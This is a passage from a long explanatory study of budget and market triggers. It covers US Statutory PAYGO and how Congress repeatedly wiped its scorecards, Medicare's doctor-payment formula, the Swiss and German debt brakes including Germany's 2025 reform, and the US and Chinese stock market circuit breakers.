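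The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010 (Statutory PAYGO) revived the 1990 pay-as-you-go rule for new tax and benefit laws. OMB records the cost of these laws on two scorecards, one covering five years and the other ten. It enters each law's average yearly cost in every year of the period. The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) gives an example: laws that cost $10 billion over five years and $40 billion over ten add $2 billion a year to the first scorecard and $4 billion a year to the second. If either scorecard shows a cost for the coming test year when a session of Congress ends, the President must order a sequester of mandatory programs within 14 working days, and the cut must cover the larger of the two figures.

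No President has ever had to order spending cuts under the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010, although Congress has passed many laws that increased deficits. The act left out some costs that legislators knew were coming, such as the extension of middle-class tax cuts and higher Medicare payments to doctors through 2011. It also exempted anything Congress designated as an emergency. Congress then wrote exemptions into new laws, keeping all or part of 82 laws off the act's scorecards from 2010 to 2025. The largest was the tax law of January 2013, which would have added $3.9 trillion to the ten-year tally. Both parties did this, for tax cuts and for spending.

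Congress has also erased whatever had accumulated. It has done so five times, according to the same report, with these amounts in billions of dollars:

| Date of law | Erased from five-year scorecard | Erased from ten-year scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | −1.7 | −55.2 |
| August 2019 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| December 2020 | 19.5 | 39.9 |
| December 2024 | 2,208.6 | 2,415.6 |
| November 2025 | 2,645.6 | 4,440.2 |

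The minus signs mean that the 2018 law erased a net saving, which made the rule slightly stricter. The sums then grew much larger, partly because Congress had tried a third method, postponement. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Congress to Wipe $3.4 Trillion from PAYGO Scorecard* records that the pandemic relief law of March 2021 added about $2 trillion to the scorecard. Later laws delayed the resulting debit instead of cancelling it, and the delayed debits accumulated in a single year. At the start of the 2024 session, the five-year scorecard showed about $1.7 trillion for 2025 alone, according to the Office of Management and Budget (2025). Congress erased the entire balance that December.

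In July 2025, Republicans enacted a tax and spending law that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. *CBO's Estimates of the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Effects of Public Law 119-21* (2025) calculated that the law would require a sequester of $415 billion in fiscal 2026. The PAYGO act limited Medicare cuts to 4 percent, or $45 billion. The other $370 billion would have to come from the remaining programs, which had only about $120 billion that the government could legally cancel. Even if OMB canceled all of it, the cuts would fall $250 billion short. Farm support was among the spending at risk, and Agri-Pulse's *Congress likely to block automatic farm program spending cut* reported that waivers had become so routine that some people asked why the PAYGO act was still on the books.

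Republicans could not easily write an exemption into the law itself because they had passed it by reconciliation, a procedure that lets certain budget bills pass the Senate with a simple majority. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory PAYGO and Budget Reconciliation Legislation* explains that an exemption could count as extraneous matter in such a bill. Republicans therefore needed a second bill and, in practice, 60 Senate votes, which gave the Democratic minority some power over the trigger. They had faced the same problem with their 2017 tax law and had put the exemption in a stopgap funding bill.

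Democrats used the pending cuts mainly as a line of attack. The House Budget Committee Democrats' *Trump's Big Ugly Law Triggers $536 Billion in Medicare Cuts* (2025) blamed the new law for a decade of Medicare cuts under the sequester. In November, enough Democrats voted for the funding bill that ended that autumn's government shutdown to pass it, and one clause set both PAYGO scorecards to zero. The Washington Examiner's *Congress used government funding bill to ‘erase’ $3.4 trillion in deficits* quotes Romina Boccia of the Cato Institute, who told the news outlet The Center Square why the clause was included: "It was all about getting those 60 votes". The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO* says this avoided up to $200 billion in cuts.

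The Office of Management and Budget's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (January 2026) entered debits of $529 billion and $444 billion a year and then subtracted them in full. In a footnote, OMB objected to the baseline that the PAYGO act required, which counted extending the 2017 tax cuts as a cost because they had been due to expire. The administration argued that the tax cuts should count as already permanent, in which case the 2025 law would save $1.4 trillion and earn a credit. OMB followed the statutory rule this time, but the dispute gives future drafters an easy way to disarm the trigger by changing the baseline, without touching the scorecards.

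Early in 2026, Congress passed a spending law that again excluded the effects of several of its own divisions from the scorecards (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Because the previous wipe cleared the scorecards for every year, the test at the end of the 2026 session depends only on what Congress enacted during that session. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that Senate leaders were preparing a bill in early December to combine stopgap funding with defense policy and other business. Congress enacted most of the earlier wipes in bills like this.

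### Medicare's payment formula

Congress enacted the Sustainable Growth Rate formula in 1997 to stop Medicare's spending on doctors from growing faster than the economy could support. Each year officials compared total spending on physician services since 1996 with a target that grew with the number of patients, doctors' costs, changes in the law and economic output per person. If spending had exceeded the target, the formula lowered the fee for every service, regardless of which doctors had caused the excess.

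The formula cut doctors' Medicare fees by about 5 percent in 2002. Doctors warned that they would stop taking Medicare patients, and from 2003 onward Congress overrode every further cut, passing 17 laws known in Washington as "doc fixes".

Most of Congress's fixes lasted a year or less and left the formula in place. Later fixes required the formula to set subsequent fees as if the fix had never happened. Suppose the fee for a visit is $100 and the formula calls for a 5 percent cut every year. If Congress freezes the fee for four years, the formula's fee in the fifth year is $100 × 0.95⁵, or about $77, so the pending cut is 23 percent. The cuts doctors actually faced grew in a similar way, from about 5 percent for 2007 to 10 percent for 2008, 21 percent for 2010 and 27 percent for 2012.

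Each override thus made the next scheduled cut larger and another override more likely. In 2010 Congress needed five laws to hold off the cut. It missed a deadline that June, and Medicare briefly paid claims at the lower rate until Congress restored the money retroactively.

Hardly anyone defended the formula by then, but the official cost of repealing it was high. CBO has to base its forecasts on current law, so it assumed that the cuts would happen and counted any repeal as new spending. At its peak, the estimate was around $300 billion over ten years. Slower growth in health spending then cut the estimate by more than half, and in April 2015 Congress repealed the formula with large majorities from both parties.

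The replacement law set modest fee changes directly, and doctors soon wanted more. KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026) reports that Congress has added temporary money nearly every year since 2021. The latest addition, 2.5 percent, expires at the end of 2026, which accounts for most of an average 2.31 percent cut due in 2027. Eleven years after the repeal, Bettelheim's *Why Congress can't avoid Medicare cuts to docs* (2026) still refers to "perennial doc fixes".

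### A warning and a board without members

Medicare's funding warning, a soft trigger tied to general revenue reaching a 45 percent share of Medicare spending, required much less of Congress. The trustees issued the first warning in 2007, and President George W. Bush sent Congress a bill in February 2008, as the law required. The law also gave such a bill a fast track to the floor. In July the Democratic House voted to suspend its part of that procedure, and in January 2009 it did so again for the next two years. The trustees repeated the warning every year through 2013, and President Obama sent no proposal in response.

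The House could do this alone because the fast track was a rule about its own debates, and each chamber controls its own rules. Canceling a sequester, by contrast, requires the House, the Senate and usually the President. A procedural trigger is therefore weaker than it looks, even when it is written into a statute.

The Independent Payment Advisory Board was a much stronger device. Congress created it in the Affordable Care Act of 2010. If Medicare's chief actuary projected that spending per patient would grow faster than a target, the 15-member board had to propose savings. The health secretary then had to carry out the proposal unless Congress replaced it with equivalent savings or waived that requirement with a three-fifths majority in the Senate. The board could not cut benefits or raise premiums, so the savings would have come largely from lower Medicare payments.

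No president ever nominated anyone to the board. The trigger could still operate with the seats empty, because the secretary had to write the proposal if the board failed to. It did not fire because growth in Medicare spending stayed below the target in every test through 2017. Opponents attacked the board without waiting for the trigger to fire. Republicans called the members unelected rationers, doctors and drug companies lobbied against the board, and many Democrats disliked giving up the power to set payments.

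The drafters had tried to make the board hard to abolish by creating a special repeal procedure that was available only in 2017 and required three-fifths majorities in both chambers. Congress let that date pass and repealed the board with an ordinary law in February 2018, in the same budget deal that raised the spending caps. The board's opponents had had eight quiet years to organize, while the people who might have gained from lower Medicare costs had seen no benefit to defend.

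### Who was hurt and who could stop it

Severity alone doesn't explain which triggers survived. The 2013 sequester was much larger in dollars than many of the cuts to doctors' Medicare payments that Congress blocked, but it spread the loss over hundreds of accounts at rates mostly between 2 and 10 percent. Agencies could absorb some of it by delaying purchases or leaving jobs empty. The doctors' formula would have taken a fifth or more from one well-organized profession, whose patients are older people who vote. When part of the sequester caused a concentrated, visible loss at airports, Congress removed that part within a week.

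The partisan division mattered at least as much. In 2013 many Republicans gained lower spending by letting the cuts run, and they could block any replacement that included taxes. Neither party gained from cutting doctors' fees. Legislators disagreed about how to pay for each fix but agreed on passing one, so nobody who could block a fix defended the formula.

Statutory PAYGO has a deeper flaw. It records a debit only when Congress and the President enact a law that increases deficits, and they can include the override in that same law. Reconciliation is the exception, because it lets a majority pass the law without the additional votes needed to exempt it from PAYGO. Even then, a minority that blocked the exemption would be forcing cuts to Medicare. In 2025, Democrats had good reason to accuse Republicans of triggering those cuts but not to let them happen.

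The comparison rests on a few cases that differ in several ways at once. The 2011 trigger also had the clearest indicator, and the law allowed the government to carry out its penalty in full. Neither was true of PAYGO in 2025. Still, the sequester's history is a partial test, because Congress applied one law to different groups. The small, scattered cuts to mandatory programs stayed, the caps rose once both parties wanted more money, and the furloughs lasted days. Of the three sequester rules now in federal law, from 2010, 2011 and 2023, only the 2011 rule has ever been triggered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare and Budget Sequestration*.

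### Savings won by the threat

Defenders of triggers, such as Penner and Steuerle, can reply that overrides have often come with other savings. Congress paid for most of the doc fixes with savings elsewhere, usually from other parts of the health budget. The first deal to raise the spending caps, in December 2013, added about $63 billion over two years and included $85 billion of savings over ten. Congress might not have looked for any of these savings without a threatened cut to replace.

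About a third of the 2013 savings, however, came from extending the sequester of mandatory programs by two years, so Congress paid for relief from one part of the trigger by promising to keep the other part running a decade later. Two months later it reversed most of the deal's cut to military pensions and paid for that by extending the sequester another year. The 2020 pandemic relief law, which suspended the Medicare cut, also extended the sequester through 2030. The Office of Management and Budget's *BBEDCA 251A Sequestration Report FY2023* (2022) lists these extensions, and its *FY 2027 BBEDCA Sequestration* (2026) adds five more laws that have lengthened the Medicare cut in 2032.

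By 2019, the savings Congress required in exchange for raising the caps had become much smaller than the increases. That year's deal raised the caps by about $320 billion over two years and saved $55 billion over ten, with 71 percent of the savings coming from extending the sequester. Congress also used the sequester to offset the cost of doc fixes. CBO estimated that the April 2014 fix would cost $17.7 billion over five years but save $1.2 billion over ten. Without its changes to the sequester, the law would have cost $3.7 billion over ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service.

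CBO counts the savings from such extensions, but OMB gives them no credit on the PAYGO scorecards because a future Congress has time to avoid each year's sequester. The mandatory cuts have taken effect every year, apart from the pandemic relief for Medicare, so CBO's treatment has been closer to the outcome so far. However, legislators obtained many of these savings by extending the one trigger that was already working, and they scheduled the added cuts for years when few of them expected to be in office.

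The 2015 repeal of the formula also ended the pressure on doctors' fees. It added $142 billion to projected deficits over ten years, and Congress excluded the full amount from the PAYGO scorecards.

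## The Swiss and German debt brakes

Congress could undo each of these American triggers with an ordinary law. Switzerland and Germany put their debt brakes, which limit how much the government may borrow in a year, in their constitutions. Changing the Swiss constitution requires the consent of a majority of voters and of most of the cantons, the country's 26 member states. Changing the German one requires two-thirds of both the Bundestag, the elected parliament, and the Bundesrat, where the state governments vote. The Swiss brake has lasted since 2003 with a few adjustments. Germany's parliament reformed its brake in March 2025, three weeks after the winner of the February election had ruled out an early reform.

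### The Swiss formula

Before the debt brake, Switzerland had a vaguer constitutional rule. From 1958 an article required the government to reduce its accumulated deficit, but nothing happened if it failed to. Federal debt almost tripled in the nine years to 1999 and passed 100 billion francs, about a quarter of GDP, according to *The Swiss debt brake* (2013) by the Swiss Federal Council, the country's cabinet. The Council attributed much of the increase to a long slump and the cost of public pension funds. It also pointed out that spending is easier to raise than taxes, because Parliament can usually increase spending by a simple majority, while raising the main federal taxes takes a constitutional amendment. In a referendum in December 2001, 84.7 percent of voters approved the debt brake, with majorities in all 26 cantons.

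The brake sets a ceiling on each year's budget:

spending ceiling = expected receipts × (trend GDP ÷ expected GDP).

Trend GDP is an estimate of what the economy would produce in a year of neither boom nor recession. In a recession the economy produces less than that, so the fraction is greater than 1 and the government may spend more than it collects. Suppose that trend GDP is 750 billion francs and that the government collects a tenth of whatever the economy produces (all amounts in billions of francs):

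| Year | GDP | Receipts | Trend GDP ÷ GDP | Ceiling | Balance if spending reaches the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession | 720 | 72 | 1.042 | 75 | −3 |
| Normal | 750 | 75 | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| Boom | 780 | 78 | 0.962 | 75 | +3 |

In the recession, the government loses 3 billion francs in taxes, and the formula lets it borrow exactly that much. In the boom, it has to save the extra 3 billion. Under the Gramm-Rudman targets, which Congress had fixed in dollars, a mild slowdown increased the required cuts. The Swiss ceiling stays at 75 billion throughout, but only if receipts rise and fall in proportion to GDP, as Swiss officials assume. Actual deficits and surpluses under the formula are usually smaller than in this example. For 2027, the Swiss Federal Finance Administration's *Compliance with the debt brake* (2026) puts the fraction at 1.007, which allows a deficit of 653 million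 francs in the ordinary budget. The government plans to use 469 million of it.

Nobody can observe trend GDP, so officials estimate it by smoothing 24 years of data. Under their first method, a slump lowered the estimated trend, which made the permitted deficit too small, so they replaced the method for the 2004 budget. Beljean and Geier (2013), in *The Swiss Debt Brake*, explain that the designers kept the calculation simple because politicians and voters might lose confidence in one they could not follow. Both authors worked for the Federal Finance Administration, which helps run the brake.

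### The compensation account

Because forecasts can be wrong, officials recalculate the ceiling after the year ends, using actual receipts. They record the difference between this corrected ceiling and actual spending in a running tally called the compensation account. Suppose that in the normal year above, GDP was on trend, but the government spent 75 billion francs and collected only 73 billion. The corrected ceiling is 73 billion, so officials debit the account 2 billion. If the account started at zero, Parliament must lower the ceilings of later years until it has made up the 2 billion. When the account's deficit exceeds 6 percent of the past year's spending, here 4.5 billion, Parliament has three years to eliminate the excess.

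An optimistic forecast therefore only delays a cut in Switzerland, whereas under the American deficit targets it could prevent one permanently. The Swiss formula also excludes one-off receipts such as asset sales, so the government cannot meet the limit by selling its loans, as Congress did for fiscal 1987.

The Federal Council wanted surpluses in the account to raise later spending ceilings. Parliament refused, so credits accumulated, reaching 20.1 billion francs by the end of 2023, according to the Swiss Federal Finance Administration's *Debt brake*. The development organization Alliance Sud objects that the government cannot draw on its savings from good years. The credit does absorb mistakes, however. In 2023 the budget had a structural deficit of 0.4 billion francs, meaning a deficit beyond what the state of the economy allowed, and Parliament did not have to make up for it because the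 account held so much credit.

The escape clause covers events outside the federal government's control, such as natural disasters and severe recessions. A majority of all members in each chamber can then raise the ceiling, as long as the extra spending equals at least 0.5 percent of the ceiling. Some critics called the clause a loophole, and Parliament later required the government to pay back the extra spending from the ordinary budget, normally within six years.

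### Two extensions and a falling debt

The brake ran into trouble almost as soon as it took effect. Receipts for 2002 came in about 4 billion francs below budget and revealed a structural deficit that the brake required the government to eliminate in the 2004 budget. The Federal Council thought eliminating it so suddenly would make the recession much worse. Parliament cut some spending but also amended the budget act to raise the 2004 spending ceiling by 3 billion francs, then reduced this allowance by 1 billion a year. It did not need to amend the constitution, which leaves the details of the brake to ordinary law.

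After the pandemic, Parliament again extended the repayment deadline, this time to 2035, as the Swiss federal government's *The debt brake* reports. The government had used the escape clause to make 30 billion francs available, and repaying this on the normal schedule would have meant austerity or higher taxes. The constitution protects the duty to compensate, but Parliament controls the timetable and has lengthened it both times the rule would have been painful to follow. Parliament did keep the duty itself, which Congress rarely did with its own triggers.

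The escape clause has also covered a less obvious emergency, the cost of refugees from Ukraine. This cost was still 470 million francs in the 2026 budget and moves into the ordinary budget from 2027. The Federal Council conceded in 2013 that what counts as uncontrollable is partly a political judgment.

Some borrowing falls outside the ceiling. The treasury lent money to a fund for large railway projects, and in 2013 the government expected these loans to peak at 8 billion francs. It had already postponed the repayment deadline several times. The government argued that the loans did not evade the brake, since the law required the fund to repay them, but it recommended using such loans very sparingly.

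Swiss federal debt fell by about 27 billion francs between 2003 and 2019, before the pandemic pushed it up again. Beljean and Geier report that it fell from 28.2 percent of GDP at the end of 2002 to 19.5 percent in 2012.

### Germany's 60 billion euros

Germany adopted a debt brake in 2009, largely on the Swiss model. It limited the federal government's structural deficit to 0.35 percent of GDP, or 14 billion euros in an economy of 4 trillion, and allowed the states none. The escape clause applied to natural disasters and to unusual emergencies beyond the government's control. A majority of the Bundestag's members could invoke it if they also adopted a repayment plan. A governing coalition normally has that majority, so it could suspend the rule without the two-thirds majority needed to change it.

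The Bundestag suspended the limit in 2020 because of the pandemic, and again in 2021 and 2022. In 2021 it authorized 60 billion euros more borrowing than the government turned out to need. A new coalition of Social Democrats (SPD), Greens and Free Democrats wanted to use this money for climate policy. In February 2022 it passed a law that retroactively changed the 2021 budget and moved the 60 billion into an off-budget fund, which became the Climate and Transformation Fund. The borrowing would count toward 2021, when the limit was suspended, but the government could spend the money years later, when the limit might apply again. The Pentagon had moved its payday in 1989 for much the same reason, though the sum was far smaller.

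The difference was that somebody could take the German government to court. A quarter of the Bundestag's members may ask the Federal Constitutional Court to review a law, and 197 members of the opposition Christian Democrats (CDU and CSU) did so. In 2022, in *Application for preliminary injunction against transfer of EUR 60 billion borrowing authorisation*, the court declined to freeze the money while it considered the case. It declared the law void in its *Judgment of 15 November 2023*.

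The court gave three reasons. First, the emergency must cause the extra borrowing. Legislators have wide latitude to judge whether it does, but the more latitude they claim, the more fully they must explain their judgment. Second, a budget covers one year, so a government cannot borrow under one year's emergency and spend the money in later years outside the limit. Third, parliament must adopt a supplementary budget before the year ends, and this one was about seven weeks late.

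The court still allowed governments to use the escape clause if they did so properly. Soon afterwards, with only weeks of the year left, the coalition declared an emergency for 2023 as well. *Exceptional emergency situation also in 2023*, published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the CDU, urged a return to the brake so that Germany would have room to borrow in the next crisis. For later years the coalition had to find the money within the limit. It broke up in November 2024 when the Free Democratic finance minister refused to suspend the brake again.

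### Three weeks in 2025

The Union had campaigned on keeping the brake. On February 25, 2025, two days after winning the election, its leader Friedrich Merz ruled out a reform in the near future. On March 18 the Bundestag passed one. It had three main parts, which Dullien (2026), in *Reform der Schuldenbremse*, summarizes:

- Defense spending above 1 percent of GDP no longer counts toward the limit, however large it is.
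- A separate fund may borrow up to 500 billion euros over twelve years for infrastructure and climate protection.
- The states may together run a structural deficit of 0.35 percent of GDP.

The adjustment for the business cycle and the emergency clause stayed in place.

Merz attributes his change of mind to February 28, when President Trump and President Zelensky of Ukraine quarreled in front of cameras at the White House. He has since claimed that NATO would have broken apart if Germany had not loosened the brake. But he also had a deadline. In the outgoing Bundestag, the Union, the SPD and the Greens together had the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution. They would lose it when the new Bundestag met, which had to happen within 30 days of the election, so they passed the amendment in the old one.

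This was a policy window in Kingdon's sense, and an unusually clear one, because everybody involved knew the date it would close. It also attracted other measures, as policy windows tend to. The commentary *Merz und die Schuldenbremse* accepts that the quarrel in Washington explains the defense exemption, but points out that Germany's bridges were crumbling before it. The infrastructure fund and the states' new borrowing had a deadline only because the votes for them were also about to disappear. The opposition called the vote a fiscal coup.

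Once the German brake was entrenched, the people who needed a window of opportunity were those who wanted to loosen it, not those who wanted to impose it. The coalition that governed until 2024 had a majority and badly wanted to borrow, but it could not loosen the brake. That became possible only when a security scare arose while a departing parliament was still sitting, nearly sixteen years after the brake was adopted.

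### The reform debate in 2026

The new coalition of Union and SPD had promised a more considered reform, and in July 2025 it appointed an expert commission to find ways of permanently allowing more investment. Schuster-Johnson (2025), in *Eine Agenda für die Expertenkommission zur Schuldenbremse*, had suggested that the commission simplify the rules, align them with the European Union's and rewrite the emergency clause for a less certain world. Feld (2026), in *Für eine Schuldenbremse mit Biss*, wanted a strict brake. He is an economist and chairs the academic advisory board of the Wirtschaftsrat, a business association close to the CDU. The Grüne Bundestagsfraktion (2026), in *Schuldenbremsenreformkommission droht zu scheitern*, argued for exempting investment in the future and accused the Union of blocking a deal.

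In June 2026 the commission tried a compromise it called a "breathing" debt brake, but the attempt failed. In July ntv's *Kommission zur Reform der Schuldenbremse kann sich offenbar nicht einigen* (2026) reported that Finance Minister Lars Klingbeil would receive three separate proposals. The coalition parties were no closer to agreement than their experts, according to the Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Schwarz-Rot* (2026).

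Meanwhile, borrowing grew. The German government plans to spend about 150 billion euros on defense in 2027 and to borrow roughly two-thirds of it, according to taz's *Wirtschaftsexperten zu Haushalt für 2027*. Including the special funds for the armed forces and infrastructure, it expects to take on about 210 billion euros of new debt that year. The economic research institute ifo found that in the first half of 2026, more than half of the infrastructure fund's borrowing produced no matching increase in federal investment, mainly because the government invested less from its regular budget. An off-budget fund can thus loosen a debt brake even when all its money goes to its stated purpose, because it pays for bridges that the regular budget would have covered and frees that money for other uses.

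The Stability Council, which monitors federal and state finances, expects public debt to rise from 62.8 percent of GDP in 2025 to 78.25 percent in 2030, according to a Reuters report on cash.ch, *Expertengremium rechnet mit stark steigender Verschuldung in Deutschland*. The Bundesbank's *Public finances* (2026) forecasts about 70 percent by 2028 and names defense as the main cause. Klingbeil replies that leaving the investment backlog alone would cost far more in the long run.

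In November 2026 the German Council of Economic Experts, which advises the government, proposed a gradual way back. From 2031 the share of defense spending that the regular budget has to cover would rise by a quarter of a percent of GDP every year. HeadTopics' *Sachverständigenrat warnt vor Schuldenfalle und fordert Sparmaßnahmen* gives the council's projections for this and two other paths:

| Yearly rise in the 1 percent threshold from 2031 | Projected public debt |
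|---|---|
| None | 98 percent of GDP in 2040 |
| 0.25 points | Peaks at 87 percent in 2037 |
| 0.5 points | At most 76.6 percent |

The council's chair, Monika Schnitzer, wants this schedule in the constitution, although she considers the old brake stricter than it needed to be (Schnitzer 2026, *Lektionen für die Reform der Schuldenbremse*). Her proposal is itself a trigger, since today's legislators would commit their successors to cuts or taxes that start after the next election. It needs a two-thirds majority in the Bundestag. The Union, the SPD and the Greens together fall short of that, so it cannot pass without votes from the far-right AfD or the Left. The same majority is needed to loosen the brake further or to remove the defense exemption, which is now also in the constitution.

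### Whether the brakes lowered debt

Swiss debt fell after 2003, but Switzerland might have borrowed less even without the debt brake. To estimate the brake's effect, economists have mostly used the synthetic control method, which compares Switzerland after 2003 with a weighted average of other countries that matches its path before then. Pfeil and Feld (2016), in *Does the Swiss Debt Brake Induce Sound Federal Finances?*, found that the brake improved the budget balance by about 3.6 percentage points on average over five years. Salvi, Schaltegger and Schmid (2020), in *Fiscal Rules Cause Lower Debt*, found that it reduced the debt ratio.

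The brake's effect may be hard to separate from that of public opinion, because 85 percent of voters had just endorsed it. If the Swiss had turned against debt around 2001, their politicians might have cut deficits even without a formula, and an average of other countries would not reflect that change in opinion. In an earlier version of their paper, Salvi and colleagues credited the brake's precise target, wide scope and strict enforcement, but warned that the result might not carry over to countries with different cultures and institutions.

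Beljean and Geier argue that the Swiss preference for sound finances was not enough without a rule that applied it to particular budgets. Polls and votes suggest that the preference is long-standing, yet debt soared in the 1990s. Governments had spent the extra revenue from the boom of the 1980s, but they saved much of the extra revenue they received between 2005 and 2008, when the brake was in force. Beljean and Geier admit, though, that strong growth made the brake easy to obey and that nobody can know what would have happened without the brake.

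The Federal Council attributes the falling debt to better growth than expected, errors in forecasting receipts, and departments spending less than their budgets allowed, which fits this middle position. The brake caused little of that directly, but it stopped Parliament from spending the windfalls in later years, and this probably accounts for most of its effect. An effect as large as the one Pfeil and Feld estimate is harder to explain this way.

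Most cantons have debt brakes too. Burret and Feld (2016) found that cantonal rules tend to reduce the budget swings around elections and the deficits that follow economic shocks. However, cantons choose their own rules, so thrifty voters could again explain part of the result.

The German debate has been more about investment. Feld et al. (2024) used the same method and concluded that the brake had not harmed investment. Mühlenweg et al. (2024), in *Die Schuldenbremse*, reply that Germany does not meet the method's requirements, and their refined estimates suggest that public investment was lower under the brake. Switzerland shows little sign of such a decline. Investment made up 12.0 percent of federal spending from the 1980s to 2002 and 12.2 percent from 2003 to 2011.

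The German court case is better evidence than any of these estimates that a debt brake can do more than reflect what voters already want. The 2023 ruling stopped a government from spending 60 billion euros that it had the votes to spend. The Swiss brake has never faced a majority as determined to borrow. In a 2013 survey for the business federation economiesuisse, 90 percent of respondents wanted to keep it. The Federal Council warned that year that the political balance could shift if the economy did badly for long.

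## Stock market circuit breakers in the United States and China

A stock market circuit breaker halts trading in all shares once prices have fallen by a set percentage in a day. Politicians usually have weeks or months to stop a budget trigger before it takes effect, but nobody has that long to stop a circuit breaker. The American rule has lasted since 1988, with several revisions. China's regulator suspended its own rule in January 2016 after four days, although its written terms were much like the American ones.

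### How the US rule works

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6 percent. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady concluded that planned trading halts would be better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The task force hoped that a "time-out" would inhibit panic and attract buyers by showing them how many shares were for sale, according to BloombergQuint's *Do ‘Circuit Breakers’ Calm Markets or Panic Them?*

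The exchanges write the circuit breaker rule, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, must approve it. While the market is open, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., the current version compares the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, with its value at the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
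| 7 percent | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13 percent | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20 percent | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

Each of the 15-minute halts can happen only once a day. The exemption for the last 35 minutes is meant to allow an orderly close.

The American circuit breaker is almost entirely automatic. Before the market opens, a computer system calculates the three index levels that trigger a halt. From 9:30 it receives a new value of the index every second, and if the index is down 7 percent, it sends a message to the exchanges, which halt trading in every stock. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by the exchanges with advisers from trading firms and asset managers, found that one step still depended on people. Staff at the Chicago futures exchange heard about the halt on a conference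 call and then halted related contracts by hand, about a minute late.

The group preferred an index to any single traded product because a brief shortage of buyers can distort one product's price. Pushing an index of 500 companies down by 7 percent takes an enormous amount of selling, so the indicator is much harder to manipulate than a deficit forecast. A private company calculates the index without regulatory oversight, but outsiders know the method and can check the result.

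### Revisions after 1997 and 2010

The 1988 rule set its thresholds as fixed numbers of points. A fall of 250 points in the Dow stopped trading for one hour and a fall of 400 points for two, then equal to declines of 12 and 19 percent. Share prices rose for years afterward, and by 1996 a fall of 250 points was only about 4.5 percent, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022). The Gramm-Rudman deficit targets had a similar flaw because they were fixed in dollars. In early 1997 the exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points, but prices kept rising.

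The rule first halted trading on October 27, 1997, when the Dow was down 350 points, or 4.54 percent, at 2:36 p.m. Trading resumed after half an hour and prices fell quickly. At 3:30 the Dow reached the 550-point threshold, which closed the market for the day. SEC staff pointed out that the Dow had fallen at least 4.54 percent on 11 earlier days since 1945. They also found little evidence that the market had been running out of buyers. Many people thought the halts had made things worse, since the second threshold was close to the first and traders knew that reaching it would end the day's trading.

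In April 1998 the exchanges replaced the point thresholds with declines of 10, 20 and 30 percent. In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, the Dow dropped about 9 percent and recovered within minutes, but the thresholds were too high to halt trading. Even a 10 percent drop would not have halted trading, because the first threshold applied only until 2:30 p.m. and the crash began at 2:32.

In 2012 the SEC approved the present thresholds and times of day, along with the switch to the S&P 500. The MWCB Working Group says the industry in effect split the difference between earlier thresholds that had been too low and too high. Correcting for the last failure is a crude way to choose a threshold, but the exchanges and the SEC kept the rule and revised it each time.

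### Four halts in March 2020

The new thresholds had their first use in the early weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the S&P 500 fell 7 percent on four days out of eight trading days. The MWCB Working Group gives the times and the falls from the previous close:

| Date | Start of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
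| March 16 | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On March 16, the halt came one second after the market opened, before most companies in the index had started trading. The halts went well mechanically. The exchanges stopped more than 9,000 stocks and funds in time, and every stock in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The exchanges cancelled about 5,000 options trades that were executed despite the halts.

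It is less clear whether the halts calmed the market. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they did, because prices were less volatile after trading resumed. The SEC was not convinced, because three of the halts came so early in the day that there was little prior trading to compare with, and volatility normally falls after the first part of the day anyway. It did agree that the halts had caused no apparent harm. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, thinks the market "probably would have been fine" without them (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*).

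The thresholds remained a pilot program until March 2022, when the SEC made them permanent and required the exchanges to review them. After any halt, the exchanges must send the SEC an analysis within six months. They must also review the rule whenever the market falls more than 5 percent in a day, so a near miss like the one in 2010 now leads to a review.

### Four days in China

After Chinese share prices crashed in the summer of 2015, the authorities introduced a circuit breaker at the start of 2016 to steady the market. It tracked the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A move of 5 percent stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 percent closed the market for the day. Unlike the American rule, it applied to rises as well as falls. Individual Chinese shares were already limited to daily moves of 10 percent in either direction.

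Monday, January 4 was the first trading day under the rule. At 1:12 p.m. the index was down 5 percent, and trading stopped for 15 minutes. Within about seven minutes of resuming, the index was down 7 percent and the market closed. "Without the circuit breaker mechanism, the market wouldn't have dropped so much," a Shanghai fund manager said that day in *China stocks rout on first market day of 2016* (2016).

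There were no halts on Tuesday or Wednesday. On Thursday, January 7, the index was down 5 percent by 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the opening. This time the loss reached 7 percent only one minute after trading resumed, DW reported. The market closed for the day at around 10 a.m., after about 13 minutes of trading.

That night the China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the rule from Friday. Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016) called it the shortest-lived trading rule in the history of China's markets. The commission's spokesman, Deng Ge, denied that the rule was the main reason for the slump but conceded that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect", according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). The main Shanghai index rose almost 2 percent on Friday, according to SHINE's *Circuit breaker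 suspended. Now what?*, though one day's rise is weak evidence that the suspension helped.

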